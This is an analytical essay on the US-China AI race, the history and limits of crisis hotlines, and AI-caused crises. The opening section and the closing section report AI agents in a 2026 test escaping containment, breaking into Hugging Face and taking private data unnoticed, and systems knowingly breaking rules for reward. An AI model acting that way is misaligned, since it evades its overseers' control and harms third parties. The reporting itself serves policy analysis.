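The claim about copying is the easiest of the four to test. On the same day as Bessent's warning, the FBI and two other American agencies said that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens, the units of text that models process, from American systems. A spy who stole a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, would save even more time. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Estimates vary on how many months a lead in AI has actually lasted. People who want to win the race mostly accept that copying happens and conclude that American laboratories need better security.

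Qi sums up the third claim by saying that the two countries could "win the race but lose security". If American AI became good enough to find China's missile launchers, Chinese leaders might fear losing their nuclear forces in a first strike and feel pressure to use them early in a crisis. American forces would then be in more danger because their technology had improved. Qi thinks this is worse than an ordinary security dilemma because each country also hopes to use AI to change the balance in its favour.

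Belief alone could cause some of this trouble. Triolo's example is Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced American-designed chips. If Chinese leaders thought American companies using those chips were close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most mental tasks, they might move against the island when they otherwise would not have, even if they were wrong about how close the companies were. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so two governments could each conclude from the same evidence that it was ahead, and go to war confident of winning.

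The fourth claim is that the winner might not be able to control the system it builds, which could pursue goals its builders never intended and resist correction. Rendall and colleagues cite evidence that current systems knowingly break rules to obtain a reward, including an investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July 2026. The agents escaped a test that was supposed to contain them, though this was far from a loss of control over superintelligence.

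Racing makes such a failure more likely if it persuades officials to accept risks they would otherwise refuse. Hendrycks and colleagues note that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton wanted the chance of igniting the atmosphere to be below three in a million, whereas during the Cold War some people said "better dead than Red". They fear that officials in an AI race would share that Cold War attitude and tolerate a risk of ten per cent or more.

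The four claims are partly in tension. If AI improves gradually and has no finish line, engineers should have more time to notice and correct a dangerous system, which weakens the fourth claim. If rivals can copy any lead within months, leaders have less reason to start a war for fear of being permanently overtaken, which weakens the third. The first claim fits best with the second, since both describe a long and fairly ordinary technological rivalry, and the third fits best with the fourth, since both describe a sudden and dangerous change. A writer who makes all four arguments should explain which kind of future they have in mind.

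### "A nuclear war cannot be won"

The language of unwinnable contests comes from the Cold War. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared after meeting in Geneva in November 1985 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In a much less quoted part of their joint statement, they also said that neither country would seek military superiority.

In January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, China, Russia, the United States, Britain and France repeated the sentence about nuclear war. In the full text of their statement, published in Últimas Noticias' *Rusia, China, EEUU, Gran Bretaña y Francia acuerdan evitar una guerra nuclear*, they also expressed a wish to avoid an arms race that would benefit nobody and endanger everybody.

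Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin reaffirmed the sentence in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. It appears in the last of four points in Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), after UN reform, fuel supplies and the International Criminal Court. The leaders also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but did not set a date or format or commit to a new treaty, according to Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'*. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces had expired in February.

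The declaration does not mention AI, although Gulf News lists AI among the subjects on which the leaders pledged closer cooperation. Bessent discussed both AI and talks on containing the growth of nuclear weapons in a CNBC interview the next day, A News reported. At the three-way meeting, Xi also called for mechanisms to prevent and manage crises and warned that mistrust could turn minor friction into a major conflict, according to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*.

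The statement that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" applies less well to an AI race. A nuclear war begins when a leader gives an order, so a leader can follow the rule that it must never be fought. Nobody gives an order to start an AI race. It results from separate decisions by thousands of engineers, investors and officers, and most of those decisions would be sensible even without a rival. The potential losses also differ. Both sides in a nuclear war could lose their cities in an afternoon, whereas the country that comes second in a technology may be able to buy or copy it.

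Reagan saw no contradiction between saying that nuclear war cannot be won and engaging in an arms race. The United States was building up its nuclear forces and researching missile defences at the time, and his supporters believed that this strength made war less likely. A president today could sincerely agree that nuclear war is unwinnable and still want to win the AI race, and Trump appears to hold both views.

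The 1985 sentence also drew on evidence that both governments accepted. They had tested hundreds of weapons and knew what one small bomb had done to Hiroshima. American and Chinese leaders have no shared experience of superintelligence, and Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss it as science fiction.

The analogy holds in two narrower cases. If a superintelligent system escaped human control, the country that built it would lose along with everyone else. Everyone would also lose if one country bombed the other's data centres and the fighting became nuclear. For the ordinary competition over models and drones, the closer precedents are the 1985 promise not to seek superiority and the 2022 warning about arms races. The Shenzhen declaration contains neither. This may only be because the document was short, but a promise not to seek superiority would have been hard to reconcile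 with what Trump had been saying since September.

### The best replies

People who want to win the race can grant all four claims and still ask what the United States should do about China. If American companies stopped, their Chinese competitors could carry on, and a dangerous system built in Shanghai would be no safer than one built in California. Durns argues that an agreement to stop would not help, because the Soviet Union violated several arms agreements and American officials who had supported those agreements were reluctant to admit it. He also thinks American intelligence would struggle to catch China cheating, since Beijing broke up much of the American network of sources there some fifteen years ago. The most serious problem for the critics is that showing a race is dangerous does not give either government a way out of it.

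Katzke and Futerman have the best answer to the case for racing, because they start by accepting its assumptions. Suppose superintelligence really would bring a decisive military advantage and both governments know it. China would then have every reason to attack or sabotage an American project before it finished. The United States could avoid this in only three ways:

- China might not realise what superintelligence meant, but in that case it would not be racing and the United States would have no need to.
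- The United States might keep the project secret, but data centres of that size use a great deal of power and equipment, and spies would notice.
- China might hold back because it thought it could win, but then the race would be so close that nobody could pause for safety.

The last point is a direct reply to Aschenbrenner. A comfortable lead gives a country room to be cautious, but it would also frighten a rival into acting. Rendall and colleagues add that the leader would have to want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign of that from the Trump administration. Trump did say in September that the authorities "can put guardrails" on AI, but he didn't describe any. Katzke and Futerman also warn that a small group in control of superintelligence could dominate its own country, so an American victory could end the democracy it was meant to protect.

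Drexel's argument has a related difficulty. He concedes that America's decisive nuclear advantage was very short-lived and was followed by decades of stalemate. If the same happened with AI, the United States would end up near parity with China after years of outcompeting it, and would need the cooperation that Drexel considers out of reach.

But Katzke and Futerman's argument applies only to a race for superintelligence. They say a country can try to keep a general technological lead without entering such a race. The United States can buy better drones and protect its laboratories without giving China any more reason to bomb data centres than a new class of submarine would. The must-win case is therefore defensible only as a claim that neither country can safely fall far behind. That is much less than Trump and Bessent claim, and it is compatible with agreed limits on the most dangerous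 projects.

Whether such limits are possible depends on what each government believes about the other. Katzke and Futerman think both would prefer mutual restraint if they could be confident of it, so the problem would be one of trust. Hendrycks and colleagues expect each side to suspect the other of secret work and to continue its own unless it faces a threat of force. Rendall and colleagues suggest starting with joint research on AI safety, which might succeed even if proposals for limits failed. They think it would also make whoever first built superintelligence more likely to know how to control it, though Drexel would expect little from such joint research.

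### Where the views part

Some of this disagreement comes down to how much one fears the Chinese Communist Party, or American power, and evidence is unlikely to settle it. Five of the questions are more open to evidence:

- Do hotlines work? If rivals have used them to stop real crises from growing, a line is worth having even while the race goes on. If they mostly fail when relations are bad, people who expect a long rivalry should put less faith in them.
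- Do crises caused by AI suit them? Some failures of AI may be over before anyone can pick up a phone, or leave both sides equally confused.
- Do leads last? Bessent and Drexel need a lead that holds long enough to use. Triolo's case is much stronger if rivals catch up within months.
- What does talk of a race do? It may simply describe what the two governments were going to do anyway, or it may push them into taking risks and refusing agreements they would otherwise have accepted.
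- Can either country check the other's restraint? Durns thinks China could cheat without being caught. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be large and distinctive enough to detect, and most of their case for cooperation depends on being right about that.

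## What nuclear and other hotlines have done in crises

Supporters of a new line between Washington and Beijing often cite the Cold War. The National Interest's *Hotline Diplomacy is No Cold War Relic*, for example, calls the line between Washington and Moscow an "essential brake" on worsening relations. The evidence is mixed. American and Soviet leaders used the line to explain themselves at dangerous moments, but they also used it to threaten each other, and they did not use it during some weeks when a message might have helped. Less famous arrangements between navies and notification offices have handled much more of the routine communication.

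### The missile crisis and the line of 1963

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev sent each other urgent letters through diplomatic channels, and some took many hours to arrive. According to Miller's *Nuclear Hotlines* (2020), Kennedy's advisers at one point had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess what Moscow intended. Khrushchev broadcast one reply on Radio Moscow because a diplomatic message would have taken too long.

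The idea of a direct line predated the Cuban missile crisis. The strategist Thomas Schelling and a magazine editor, Jess Gorkin, had suggested it to American officials in 1958. The United States formally proposed it in April 1962, but the negotiations stalled. They moved quickly after the crisis, with a new American proposal in December, Soviet acceptance in April 1963, and a signed agreement that June.

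The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963) required each government to keep its end of the line working at all times and deliver messages promptly to its head of government, but not to reply. The line was for "use in time of emergency", which the memorandum does not define. American officials had argued beforehand that listing every suitable situation was neither necessary nor desirable, although they had in mind military crises that moved too fast for normal consultation. The planned US-China channel for AI incidents does not define those incidents either. The 1963 precedent is only partly reassuring, because two leaders who had just been through the missile crisis could expect to recognise another one, whereas American and Chinese officials might disagree about whether a software failure was an AI incident.

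The line carried typed messages, which teleprinters printed at the other end. The two governments rejected a telephone because leaders speaking live might lose their tempers, phrase something badly or be mistranslated. With text, a leader could read a message twice and consult advisers before answering. Each side wrote in its own language and left the translation to the receiver, so each gave the other four sets of machines. The main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier.

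Crews at the American terminal in the Pentagon worked around the clock and exchanged test messages with their Soviet counterparts every hour. The first American test message, in August 1963, was the sentence about the quick brown fox, while the Soviet operators sent a description of a Moscow sunset, according to Maranzani's *In Case of Emergency the Washington Moscow Hotline Turns 50*. The Americans could not read the Soviet message at first, and technicians at both ends had to adjust the machines. A fault that is easy to fix during a routine test could be disastrous during a crisis.

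A 1971 agreement added two satellite circuits, which began working in 1978. Fax machines, added in 1986, let leaders send maps and charts, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement To Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* (1984). Since 2008 the line has carried a secure form of email. In 1971 the two governments also signed an agreement on nuclear accidents. It partly clarified what counted as an "emergency" by naming some of the events that called for a hotline message, such as a missile launch that the other side might misread.

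No upgrade removed the risk that the hotline would fail during a nuclear war. Schelling valued the hotline partly because two governments already fighting such a war would need some way to stop it. But in 1991 the strategic analyst Desmond Ball warned that the hotline would not survive a large nuclear exchange.

### The war of June 1967

The line's first real test was the Six-Day War, in which Israel, backed by the United States, fought Jordan and two countries armed by the Soviet Union, Egypt and Syria. The historians Eszter and Agnes Simon, in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (2017), found that neither government used the line in the three weeks before the fighting, while Egypt expelled UN troops from the Sinai peninsula and closed the Straits of Tiran, Israel's route to the Red Sea. The Soviet government had helped start the crisis by falsely telling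 Egypt that Israeli troops were gathering on the Syrian border. Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged letters through ordinary diplomatic channels at the end of May, but Johnson's last letter got no answer.

Israel attacked on the morning of 5 June. Johnson's adviser Walt Rostow woke him at 4:30, and Kosygin's first message reached Washington at 7:59, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note*. Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, recalled in the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation* that the Soviet operators wanted to know Johnson was physically at the machine before they would begin. By then Secretary of State Dean Rusk had cabled his Soviet counterpart through normal channels with a more specific proposal, to work through the UN Security Council.

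Kosygin's message said in general terms that the fighting should end and that the United States should influence Israel. In 2017 Simon and Simon argued that it contained nothing urgent, and that Soviet officials had probably drafted it before the war to gain time for the Arab armies. But *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline* (Simon and Simon 2020) treats the same message as an attempt to change the tone of the relationship and invite cooperation. Soviet records that might settle the question are scarce, even though this is the best-documented use of a hotline.

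On 6 June the line's speed helped little because the Soviet government was slow. The Politburo, the top Soviet decision-making body, finished a meeting at about three in the morning, but Kosygin's message giving its position did not leave Moscow for another ten hours. Johnson took five hours to reply. When his answer arrived, the two countries' ambassadors in New York were already meeting, and the American ambassador had to tell his Soviet colleague what it contained. The ambassadors then agreed on a ceasefire resolution. Forty-five minutes after the Soviet ambassador confirmed Moscow's approval, Kosygin used the hotline to tell Johnson about it.

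Johnson's reply did lead Soviet newspapers and radio to stop repeating false Egyptian claims that American aircraft were taking part in the war. Johnson denied the claims and reminded Kosygin that the Soviet Union knew where the American carriers were. The Soviet government then asked its ships in the Mediterranean, which confirmed that the claims were false. American diplomats had already complained through normal channels with little effect. However, Kosygin never told Johnson what the ships had reported, and American officials spent several more days denying the charge.

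The clearest success came on 8 June, when Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, off the Egyptian coast. Johnson told Kosygin that the American forces heading for the scene were going only to investigate. Kosygin passed this on to Egypt and told Johnson that he had done so. Thompson remembered that Johnson's consideration had made a big impression in Moscow. The message explained a visible military movement before the other side could misread it, and asked for nothing in return. (The Americans also sent the explanation through the two embassies, so the hotline's contribution was mainly speed and the president's name.)

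Two days later, with Israeli troops advancing into Syria, Kosygin sent an ultimatum. Unless the fighting stopped within hours, the Soviet Union would take "an independent decision", possibly a military one, that might lead to a clash with the United States. Johnson ordered the Sixth Fleet towards the Syrian coast, but in his hotline reply he made no threat and told Kosygin that Israel seemed about to stop. The two men exchanged six messages in a little over three hours. Because the United States no longer had an embassy in Damascus, Johnson asked Kosygin to contact the Syrians, and Kosygin did.

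The fighting ended that day, but how much the hotline contributed is unclear. Miller thinks that the ultimatum made the crisis worse for a time, and that the crisis ended partly because Israel had finished capturing the Golan Heights. Gideon Remez, in an article for History News Network, argues that the Soviet threat halted the Israeli advance. Simon and Simon give most of the credit to the Americans' calm response. If Remez is right, the hotline helped end the war by delivering a threat, a use its designers did not intend.

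The speed of the exchange also had a drawback. A Soviet intelligence officer in Washington had arranged to have lunch that day with Raymond Garthoff, a State Department official, to find out how the United States would react if Soviet forces intervened. The leaders' exchange was over before anything Garthoff said could affect it. If the exchange had gone badly, Soviet leaders would have had to decide without the information they had sent the officer to collect.

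### October 1973

By the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, the hotline was slower than ordinary diplomatic communications. Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev sent each other 30 messages that October, only eight of them by hotline. Nobody used it for the first two weeks of the war. Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, had offered it to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, just before the fighting began, but Dobrynin knew the line was reserved for the leaders and telephoned Moscow through the White House switchboard instead.

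Brezhnev used the hotline on 23 October 1973, when Israel continued fighting after a ceasefire and threatened to destroy a surrounded Egyptian army. Nixon replied that day that the United States had demanded an immediate halt, and he agreed to a second UN resolution despite doubts about its wording. The exchange may have led him to agree sooner, but it did not stop the fighting.

The most dangerous part of the crisis followed on 24 and 25 October, and the leaders handled it outside the hotline. Brezhnev sent a letter proposing a joint Soviet-American force for the Middle East and said Soviet troops might go alone if the United States refused. American officials raised the alert level of US forces worldwide, and Brezhnev waited eight hours for an answer to his letter. He went back to the hotline late on the 26th. Nixon replied within hours that he would pass on a request to let supplies through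 to the Egyptian army, and later reported that Israel had let a convoy in.

Simon and Simon argue that leaders chose the hotline, though it was slower, because its main value had become symbolic. A leader who used it was inviting the other to set suspicion aside for the length of the crisis. They think this works only if both leaders see the situation as a crisis and keep their exchange private, and that it matters most when the leaders do not already trust each other. Their account fits Brezhnev's return to the hotline after Nixon had discussed one of his letters at a press conference. However, the main evidence for trust is the tone of diplomatic letters, and a leader who only wanted supplies for an ally might have written in the same way. Simon and Simon also accept that deterrence and American pressure on Israel helped to end both wars.

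### Threats and misuse

During the 1971 war between India and Pakistan, Kissinger and an aide drafted a hotline message to Moscow "to keep up the pressure", in Kissinger's words. The 1963 memorandum did not forbid this. Taylor and Bean (2022) point out in *Close Calls* that official accounts of nuclear hotlines contain several competing ideas of what "communication" means. Under some of them, a threat counts as communication if it arrives promptly and in clear language.

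Jimmy Carter departed furthest from the hotline's intended purpose. Simon and Simon (2024), in *Emotion norm violations in small communities*, counted at least ten hotline messages between Carter and Brezhnev, on six subjects. Carter started all six exchanges, and none concerned a crisis likely to lead to nuclear war between the two countries. The first, in March 1977, was about arms-control negotiations. Soviet officials were shocked to receive it over the hotline. They answered through normal channels and privately asked Carter not to use the line that way again.

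In September 1979 Carter used the hotline to insist that the discovery of a Soviet brigade in Cuba was a matter of deep concern. The brigade had been there since 1962, and Carter privately did not believe it was a crisis. Three months later he sent what he called the sharpest message of his presidency, demanding that Soviet troops leave Afghanistan. Brezhnev ignored the demand, and Carter called his reply false on American television. In December 1980, when a Soviet invasion of Poland seemed possible, Carter's national security adviser recommended a hotline warning, arguing that the line had already been used outside crises. Soviet troops did not invade, but a public American statement carried a similar warning, so it is impossible to isolate the effect of the private one.

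Only the October 1978 exchange on Lebanon's civil war went much as the hotline's founders might have hoped. Carter asked Brezhnev to restrain Syria, and Brezhnev asked him to restrain Israel.

American officials had warned in 1962 that using the line for other matters might make it less effective. Brezhnev's increasingly angry replies suggest they were right in the short run, but the harm did not last. In 1983, when relations were very poor, Ronald Reagan proposed adding fax machines to the line, and the Soviet government agreed within 14 months.

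### Ships, missile notices and hackers

American and Soviet ships followed each other closely, and each side's aircraft flew low over the other's decks, so a careless captain could start a crisis. The navies needed something more practical than a line between leaders. In the incidents-at-sea agreement of 1972, they promised to keep a safe distance, to give agreed signals and not to simulate attacks by aiming weapons at each other's ships. The agreement works mostly by preventing encounters that would require a call. The navies also agreed to meet every year to review what had gone wrong. Miller notes that one purpose of the agreement was to let the navies settle their own accidents before political leaders became involved.

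The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers grew out of a more ambitious proposal, made in 1985 by the negotiation specialist William Ury, for a joint crisis-control centre where Americans and Soviets would work together. In 1987 the two governments agreed instead to set up a separate centre in each capital, staffed day and night. The centres became the route for notifications required by arms-control agreements, such as notice of a missile test. By the American government's count, they exchanged more than 25,000 notifications between 2011 and early 2023 under New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear forces.

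Most of these notices were routine, which makes the system useful because nobody has to decide whether sending one is a political concession. When Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, a year into its full-scale war in Ukraine, the treaty notifications stopped, but Russia said it would continue to announce missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. Even during the war, neither government wanted the other to mistake a test for an attack. But this is little evidence of how the centres would perform in a crisis, because sending a form about a planned launch is much easier than explaining an unplanned one.

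In 2013 the United States and Russia extended their crisis channels to cover computer attacks. They set up a telephone line between senior White House and Kremlin security officials and agreed to send written questions about cyber incidents through the risk reduction centres. The best-known use came on 31 October 2016, when Barack Obama's administration warned Moscow not to interfere in the American presidential election eight days later. Simon and Simon repeat a press report that Obama used the nuclear hotline, but American officials told reporters that the message went through the cyber channel.

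By that time stolen Democratic emails had been appearing online for months, so the warning could not have prevented the main damage. Obama said afterwards that the government had seen no further tampering with the election process, but he credited a face-to-face warning to Vladimir Putin in September. The Russian government denied any part in the hacking. An AI line would likewise be of limited use for asking whether an attack came from the other side if that side had decided to lie.

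### India and Pakistan, the two Koreas, and Syria

India and Pakistan have a hotline between their foreign ministries, which they agreed to in 2004 to reduce nuclear risks, and an older one between their directors general of military operations, whose offices normally talk every week. In the crises of 1999 and 2002, however, American diplomats did much to de-escalate both crises. Miller describes the United States as a kind of referee.

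The military line was more prominent in May 2025. On May 7, India struck targets in Pakistan in response to a massacre of tourists in Kashmir. The Indian director general, Rajiv Ghai, later said he had tried that day to explain the strikes to his Pakistani counterpart, who brusquely refused and indicated that a severe response was coming. On May 10, after three days of missile, drone and artillery attacks, the Pakistani general telephoned Ghai at 3:35 p.m. Indian time, and the two agreed to stop all firing at 5 p.m. India's foreign secretary announced the terms after Donald Trump had already claimed credit for American mediation, which India disputes.

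The line between the two offices failed on Wednesday but worked on Saturday. The equipment and the officers' authority had not changed, but by Saturday the Pakistani government had retaliated and was ready to stop. The call was still valuable because two governments that want a ceasefire need an exact time for it, and the generals could give orders to the units that were firing.

North and South Korea first connected a hotline in 1971, and their officials have used it for daily contact and political negotiations. But North Korea has repeatedly cut it off when relations were bad. In April 2023 it stopped answering South Korea's twice-daily calls, and it was still not answering two years later. Regular calls therefore do not guarantee that anyone will answer in a crisis, but they let a government notice on the first day that the other side has stopped answering, which gives it some warning.

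American and Russian forces in Syria had almost no trust in each other. Russia had seized Crimea the year before it joined the war in 2015, and the two countries backed opposing sides. But their aircraft were flying in the same small area, so their officers set up a hotline to keep the aircraft apart and used it regularly. In April 2017, after the United States fired missiles at a Syrian airbase, Russia announced that it was suspending the arrangement, but the two militaries were soon talking again.

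Such a line may settle little if one side denies that the forces involved are its own. In February 2018, a column of pro-government fighters that included Russian mercenaries advanced on a position held by American troops and their Syrian allies. American officers called the Russians. James Mattis, the defence secretary, told senators that the Russian command said the men were not theirs. American aircraft and artillery then destroyed the column. The call helped the two armed forces avoid fighting each other directly, but it did not save the mercenaries, because the Russian officers would not admit any connection with them. If a government denied owning a malfunctioning drone, a call about it could end the same way.

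### When governments answer

| Line | Agreed purpose | Regular traffic | Who could act on a message | What happened under strain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington-Moscow leaders' line | Emergencies, without a definition | Hourly tests | The head of government | Explanations and a threat in 1967; a minor role in 1973 |
| US-Soviet incidents-at-sea agreement | Safe conduct between ships and aircraft | Yearly reviews | Naval officers | The navies could deal with accidents themselves |
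| India-Pakistan military operations line | Firing and movements along the border | Weekly calls | Generals who direct operations | Pakistan refused an Indian call, then made one itself three days later |
| North-South Korea line | General contact | Daily calls | Officials who mostly had to refer upwards | North Korea stopped answering |
| US-Russian line over Syria | Keeping forces apart | Frequent calls | Officers running the operations | Russia suspended it briefly, then returned |

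A narrow purpose helps a hotline work because the person answering needs less authority. A Russian officer could discuss where aircraft would fly over Syria without speaking for Russia on the future of the Syrian government. A message between heads of government can cover any subject, but in 1967 the Soviet answer had to wait for the Politburo. India and China struggled even to get a hotline running. They agreed on one in 2010, but disputes over details kept it out of service for years, and in 2018 India was still asking for equal status on it.

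Routine use helps operators and working officers but can harm a line between leaders. Hourly tests kept the Moscow line ready without reducing its political weight, but Carter's message about arms-control talks reduced it somewhat, because the recipient expected a hotline message to mean danger. The case for frequent minor notices on an AI line therefore applies to duty officers. Presidents should probably save their own line for the rare incident that the officers cannot contain.

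A hotline does not make a government willing to answer it. But these cases show that lines can work even when relations are bad, although the American experience with China in 2022 and 2023 might suggest otherwise. The Syrian line worked during deep hostility because silence endangered both sides' pilots every day. North Korea could stop answering with much less immediate harm to itself. The danger of silence may also explain why China takes immediate calls on its border with India. If so, the best place for a US-China line on military AI is wherever the two countries' uncrewed systems already meet, because a side that ignored a call there could lose a ship or an aircraft within the hour.

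### Did the lines keep the peace, or did peaceful intentions produce the lines?

The fact that the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a nuclear war does not show that their hotline, set up in 1963, helped. They set it up after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them both, and governments frightened of nuclear war will be more careful in many other ways. Miller himself says that the line's existence reflects a shared interest in avoiding catastrophe. The missile crisis, which came closer to nuclear war than any other crisis, also ended peacefully without a hotline.

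The same problem affects decisions about when to use a hotline. Leaders tend to send reassuring messages when they want a crisis to end, so crises with such messages would end well more often even if the messages had no effect. The 2020 study of the hotline has a further bias because Simon and Simon, as they acknowledge, chose two crises that the superpowers managed successfully. Studying those crises is a reasonable way to find out how a hotline might help, but it cannot show how often one does. They also had few other crises to choose from, because governments have not released the records of more recent uses.

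One way around the problem is to look for a specific message that changed a specific decision. Johnson's denial on 6 June 1967 is a fairly clear example, because Soviet officials checked it and changed their broadcasts. His message about the *Liberty* is a less clear one, because Kosygin acted on it but nobody knows what he would have done without it. The ceasefire call of May 2025 set the time for firing to stop, probably sooner than a go-between could have. None of these messages changed the mind of a government that wanted to fight.

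A 2014 Chatham House report that Miller quotes says that hotlines work only if each side trusts the other to want a solution. Simon and Simon reply, in effect, that using a hotline can itself create enough trust for a few days. Kosygin's behaviour fits their view for most of the Six-Day War. It fits the Chatham House view on the last day, when Israel's failure to observe the ceasefire had made Johnson's assurances hard to believe. Simon and Simon accept that such trust will not last long if actions keep contradicting words.

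When two governments both want to avoid a war, a hotline can help them correct a false report, explain a movement of ships or agree on a time to stop firing. The evidence supports this better than the claim that hotlines prevent wars, which goes too far. A hotline is still worth having, because governments that want peace can blunder into a war, and the line costs very little compared with the forces it might keep apart.

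## Whether a call could help in a crisis caused by AI

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The claim was false and had come from a chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* on 18 September, a week before the two governments announced the AI incident channel.

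A hotline would probably not have helped here, although the case looks ideal for one. Until officials found the mistake, no American knew there was a reason to call, and once they found it, they could cancel the operation without calling.

### The ship and the chatbot

An analyst at US Special Operations Command gave the chatbot classified signals intelligence and public information, including details from the ship's manifest, according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*. The chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the conclusion into an intelligence report, which went out across the military. The report had the same format as any other, and commanders treated it as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

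Two of CNN's four sources said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said military aircraft were already in the air, according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*. Officials looked more closely at the intelligence, discovered the chatbot's part in it and stopped the operation. The ship continued its voyage. One source told CNN that the mistake had "almost started a war".

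CNN could not find out what the cargo really was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, adds that the ship was bound for Iran and that a senior analyst stopped the boarding. The other accounts of CNN's story contain neither detail, so both are doubtful. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) blames the analyst for misidentifying the material, while most accounts blame the chatbot. Both are fair, since the analyst should have checked the chatbot's output.

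Huxiu also suggests that the near miss led to the incident channel, because Scott Bessent met Chinese officials two days after CNN's story appeared. But neither government has linked the two, and the governments had been planning AI talks since at least July.

If an American officer had called a Chinese counterpart before the boarding to ask what the ship was carrying, the Chinese officer would have said the cargo was harmless, whether or not it was. The crew would also have been warned and could have thrown the cargo overboard, and Chinese intelligence would have learned that the Americans were watching the ship. The check inside the American military worked without these drawbacks. It could also have happened much earlier, because a cargo ship is slow and commanders usually have time to ask where a claim came from.

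The obvious remedy is to label any AI-generated claim and have a second analyst check it against the raw intelligence before it circulates. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the armed forces have no common rules for catching them. Some intelligence officials also said that the rapid adoption of AI was putting pressure on analysts to work faster.

A rule that humans must be involved in major military operations would not have helped. Humans were involved at every stage, from the analyst to the boarding party, but most of them did not know what they were relying on.

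Training may reduce this kind of mistake. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an experiment at the US Military Academy, found that its military subjects were less inclined than the general public to overtrust AI advice. But officers can apply that training only if they can tell that advice came from an AI, and the report on the ship apparently gave no sign that it did.

If the Americans had boarded the ship, a call would have been useful. They would have found ordinary cargo, and the Chinese government would have wanted to know whether more boardings were coming. An American officer could have said within the hour that this one was a mistake. The Chinese might not have believed that a chatbot was to blame, and proving it would have meant showing them some of the secret intelligence that the analyst had given the chatbot.

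### Four kinds of crisis

AI could cause a crisis between the two countries in at least four ways, including false intelligence. The times in this table are rough, and a real crisis could combine several rows.

| What goes wrong | Time before someone must decide | Who is likely to know first | What a call could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI produces false intelligence | Minutes for a missile warning, hours or days for a ship | The accused country, if it hears of the accusation | Little before an attack, more after one |
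| An autonomous weapon exceeds its orders | Seconds to about an hour | The ship or unit in its way | A lot, if the owner can stop it and the other side can see that it has stopped |
| An AI agent enters another state's networks | Minutes if it is doing damage, weeks if it is only looking around | The victim's network defenders, or nobody | Something, if the caller offers evidence |
| AI advice favours force | Hours to weeks | Possibly nobody | Something, as information from outside the software |

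The most dangerous false intelligence would be a warning of a missile attack. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and detecting it, confirming it and waking a leader use up much of that time. The leader could call the other government to ask whether it had launched anything, but it would deny a launch whether or not there had been one, so a second, independent sensor would provide better evidence.

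Warning software may also be least reliable in a real crisis. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) points out that few nuclear crises have ever happened, so there is little data for training an AI system to recognise one. A system trained on other kinds of crisis would be more likely to miss or misread the signals. Engineers can't fix this by collecting more examples.

### A weapon that exceeds its orders

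A call is most likely to help when an autonomous weapon goes wrong, because the weapon's owner can do something about it. In the hypothetical example of the drone boat north of Taiwan, there is time for a call. Chinese radar can also confirm that the other boats have stopped, so the commander does not have to trust the caller much.

The frigate's crew know about the collision first, while the boat's operators may know only that they have lost its signal. In many accidents, the first useful call would therefore come from the victim, asking whether the craft is American and demanding that someone stop it. An American duty officer who had heard nothing from the operators would at least learn from the call where to start looking.

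Some encounters would be too fast for a call to stop. If a swarm of drones approached a ship with automatic defences, the machines could finish shooting in seconds, and the first call would be about whether to keep fighting. If both sides' systems had been reacting to each other, each government might sincerely believe that the other's had started the fight. The officers could still agree to pull their forces back and work out the order of events later.

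Uncrewed weapons do have one advantage in a crisis. An owner who has lost control of a drone can tell the other side to destroy it if it comes too close. No pilot dies, and the owner has given up the right to complain. A government that had sent the drone to attack would rarely say this, so the offer is also good evidence that the approach was an accident. (The owner might hesitate if the other navy was likely to salvage the wreck.)

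### AI agents inside another country's networks

AI agents have already broken into outside systems without orders from the people testing them. According to Huxiu, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a test set up their own message board in July 2026 and exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Around 700 of the agents escaped the isolated environment, attacked Hugging Face's servers and took private data. The intrusion into the Australian health statistics service took place a month earlier.

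The activity in July went on for several days. OpenAI's staff had built the agents and were supposed to be watching them, but presumably they either did not notice the activity or did not understand it. OpenAI later produced a 37-page account, but a foreign government that called on the second day would probably have learned very little, because the company did not yet know what had happened.

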